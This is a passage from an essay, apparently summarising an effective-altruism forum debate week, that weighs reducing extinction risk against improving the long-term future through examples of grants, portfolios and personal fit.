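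A single international AI project would raise the same problem. It might end the race between companies and leave more time for safety, but whoever ran it could become almost impossible to remove. MacAskill and Assadi want no single country or company to dominate the institutions that govern advanced AI. Someone focused on preventing AI takeover might accept that danger to stop the race, and would therefore support a different treaty.

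### Is the question worth asking?

jackva doubted that many projects differ predictably in which aim they serve. jackva also feared that the 2025 debate week would do harm, because publicly comparing extinction with other losses could make longtermists seem out of touch with nearly everyone else who tries to do good, and drive away allies. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Discussion thread Existential Choices Debate Week*, also partly rejected the question as a guide to action because much work affects both aims.

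Someone replied to jackva that the debate took place on a forum for people who already knew the subject, not in a book or an opinion piece, and that Forethought would probably deny that so few projects differ between the two rankings. The risk to alliances is a good reason to leave distant galaxies out of a campaign for whistleblower laws, but a weaker reason for funders to avoid comparing their options.

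Another participant in the debate week found it surprisingly hard to list work that the answer would change, but wondered whether this overlap between the two priorities was suspiciously convenient. It can be, as an example with three grants of equal cost illustrates. One raises Surviving by 0.05 percentage points, another raises Flourishing by 0.05 points, and the third raises each by 0.01 points. The table shows the gain in the expected value of the future, in hundredths of a percentage point, for someone with roughly MacAskill's estimates and for a pessimist about survival.

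| Grant | *S* is 80%, *F* is 10% | *S* is 10%, *F* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Raises *S* only | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Raises *F* only | 4 | 0.5 |
| Raises both slightly | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The grant that serves both aims comes second in each column, but a funder who thought both sets of estimates equally likely would get the least from it on average. Serving both aims is an advantage only if the combined effect is large enough.

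A reader asked Moorhouse whether longtermists should radically cut their spending on pandemics and nuclear war. The ranking clearly matters to a foundation that funds work in those fields, but it matters much less to a campaigner who has already found a good way to slow AI down.

### Portfolios and personal fit

Because returns diminish, a community doesn't have to put everyone on the aim it ranks first. Suppose each doubling of a field's staff does as much good as the last, and a doubling in survival work does four times as much good as one in values work. The best division is then 80% of people on survival and 20% on values. If 1,000 people already work on survival and 20 on values, the next person would do about 12 times as much good on values as on survival.

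People can also have reasons to try a field before they know how promising it is. Jordan Arel, another commenter on Hutchinson's essay, said that so few people have looked at trajectory change that it is hard to say how tractable it is, and that at least a few should find out. If the first 20 researchers find nothing useful to do, later recruits can easily go elsewhere.

A large foundation can spread its money in this way, but most people have only one career, and their skills may matter more than the average value of a field. Even if a typical recruit would do three times as much good in values work as in pandemic defence, a virologist should still work on pandemics if she would be ten times as productive as that recruit in pandemic defence and no better than average at values work. Tobias Häberli's organisation, Pivotal, recently started a fellowship in biodefence, which he says is more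 focused on extinction than most AI safety projects.

Dai applies the same reasoning to philosophers. Very few trained philosophers worry about AI, so he would rather they left empirical research to the many other people who can do it. He doesn't expect them to solve the hardest problems in time. They could begin by explaining those problems clearly to AI researchers, political leaders and the public, who might then see why it is risky to build superintelligence before anyone has solved them.

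Personal fit can also distort people's judgement about which cause is best. Rafael Ruiz suggested to Hutchinson that longtermists have moved away from extinction partly because many of them are philosophers with no particular expertise in aligning AI. That lack of expertise may be a good reason for a philosopher to work on values, but it isn't evidence that an engineer should do the same.
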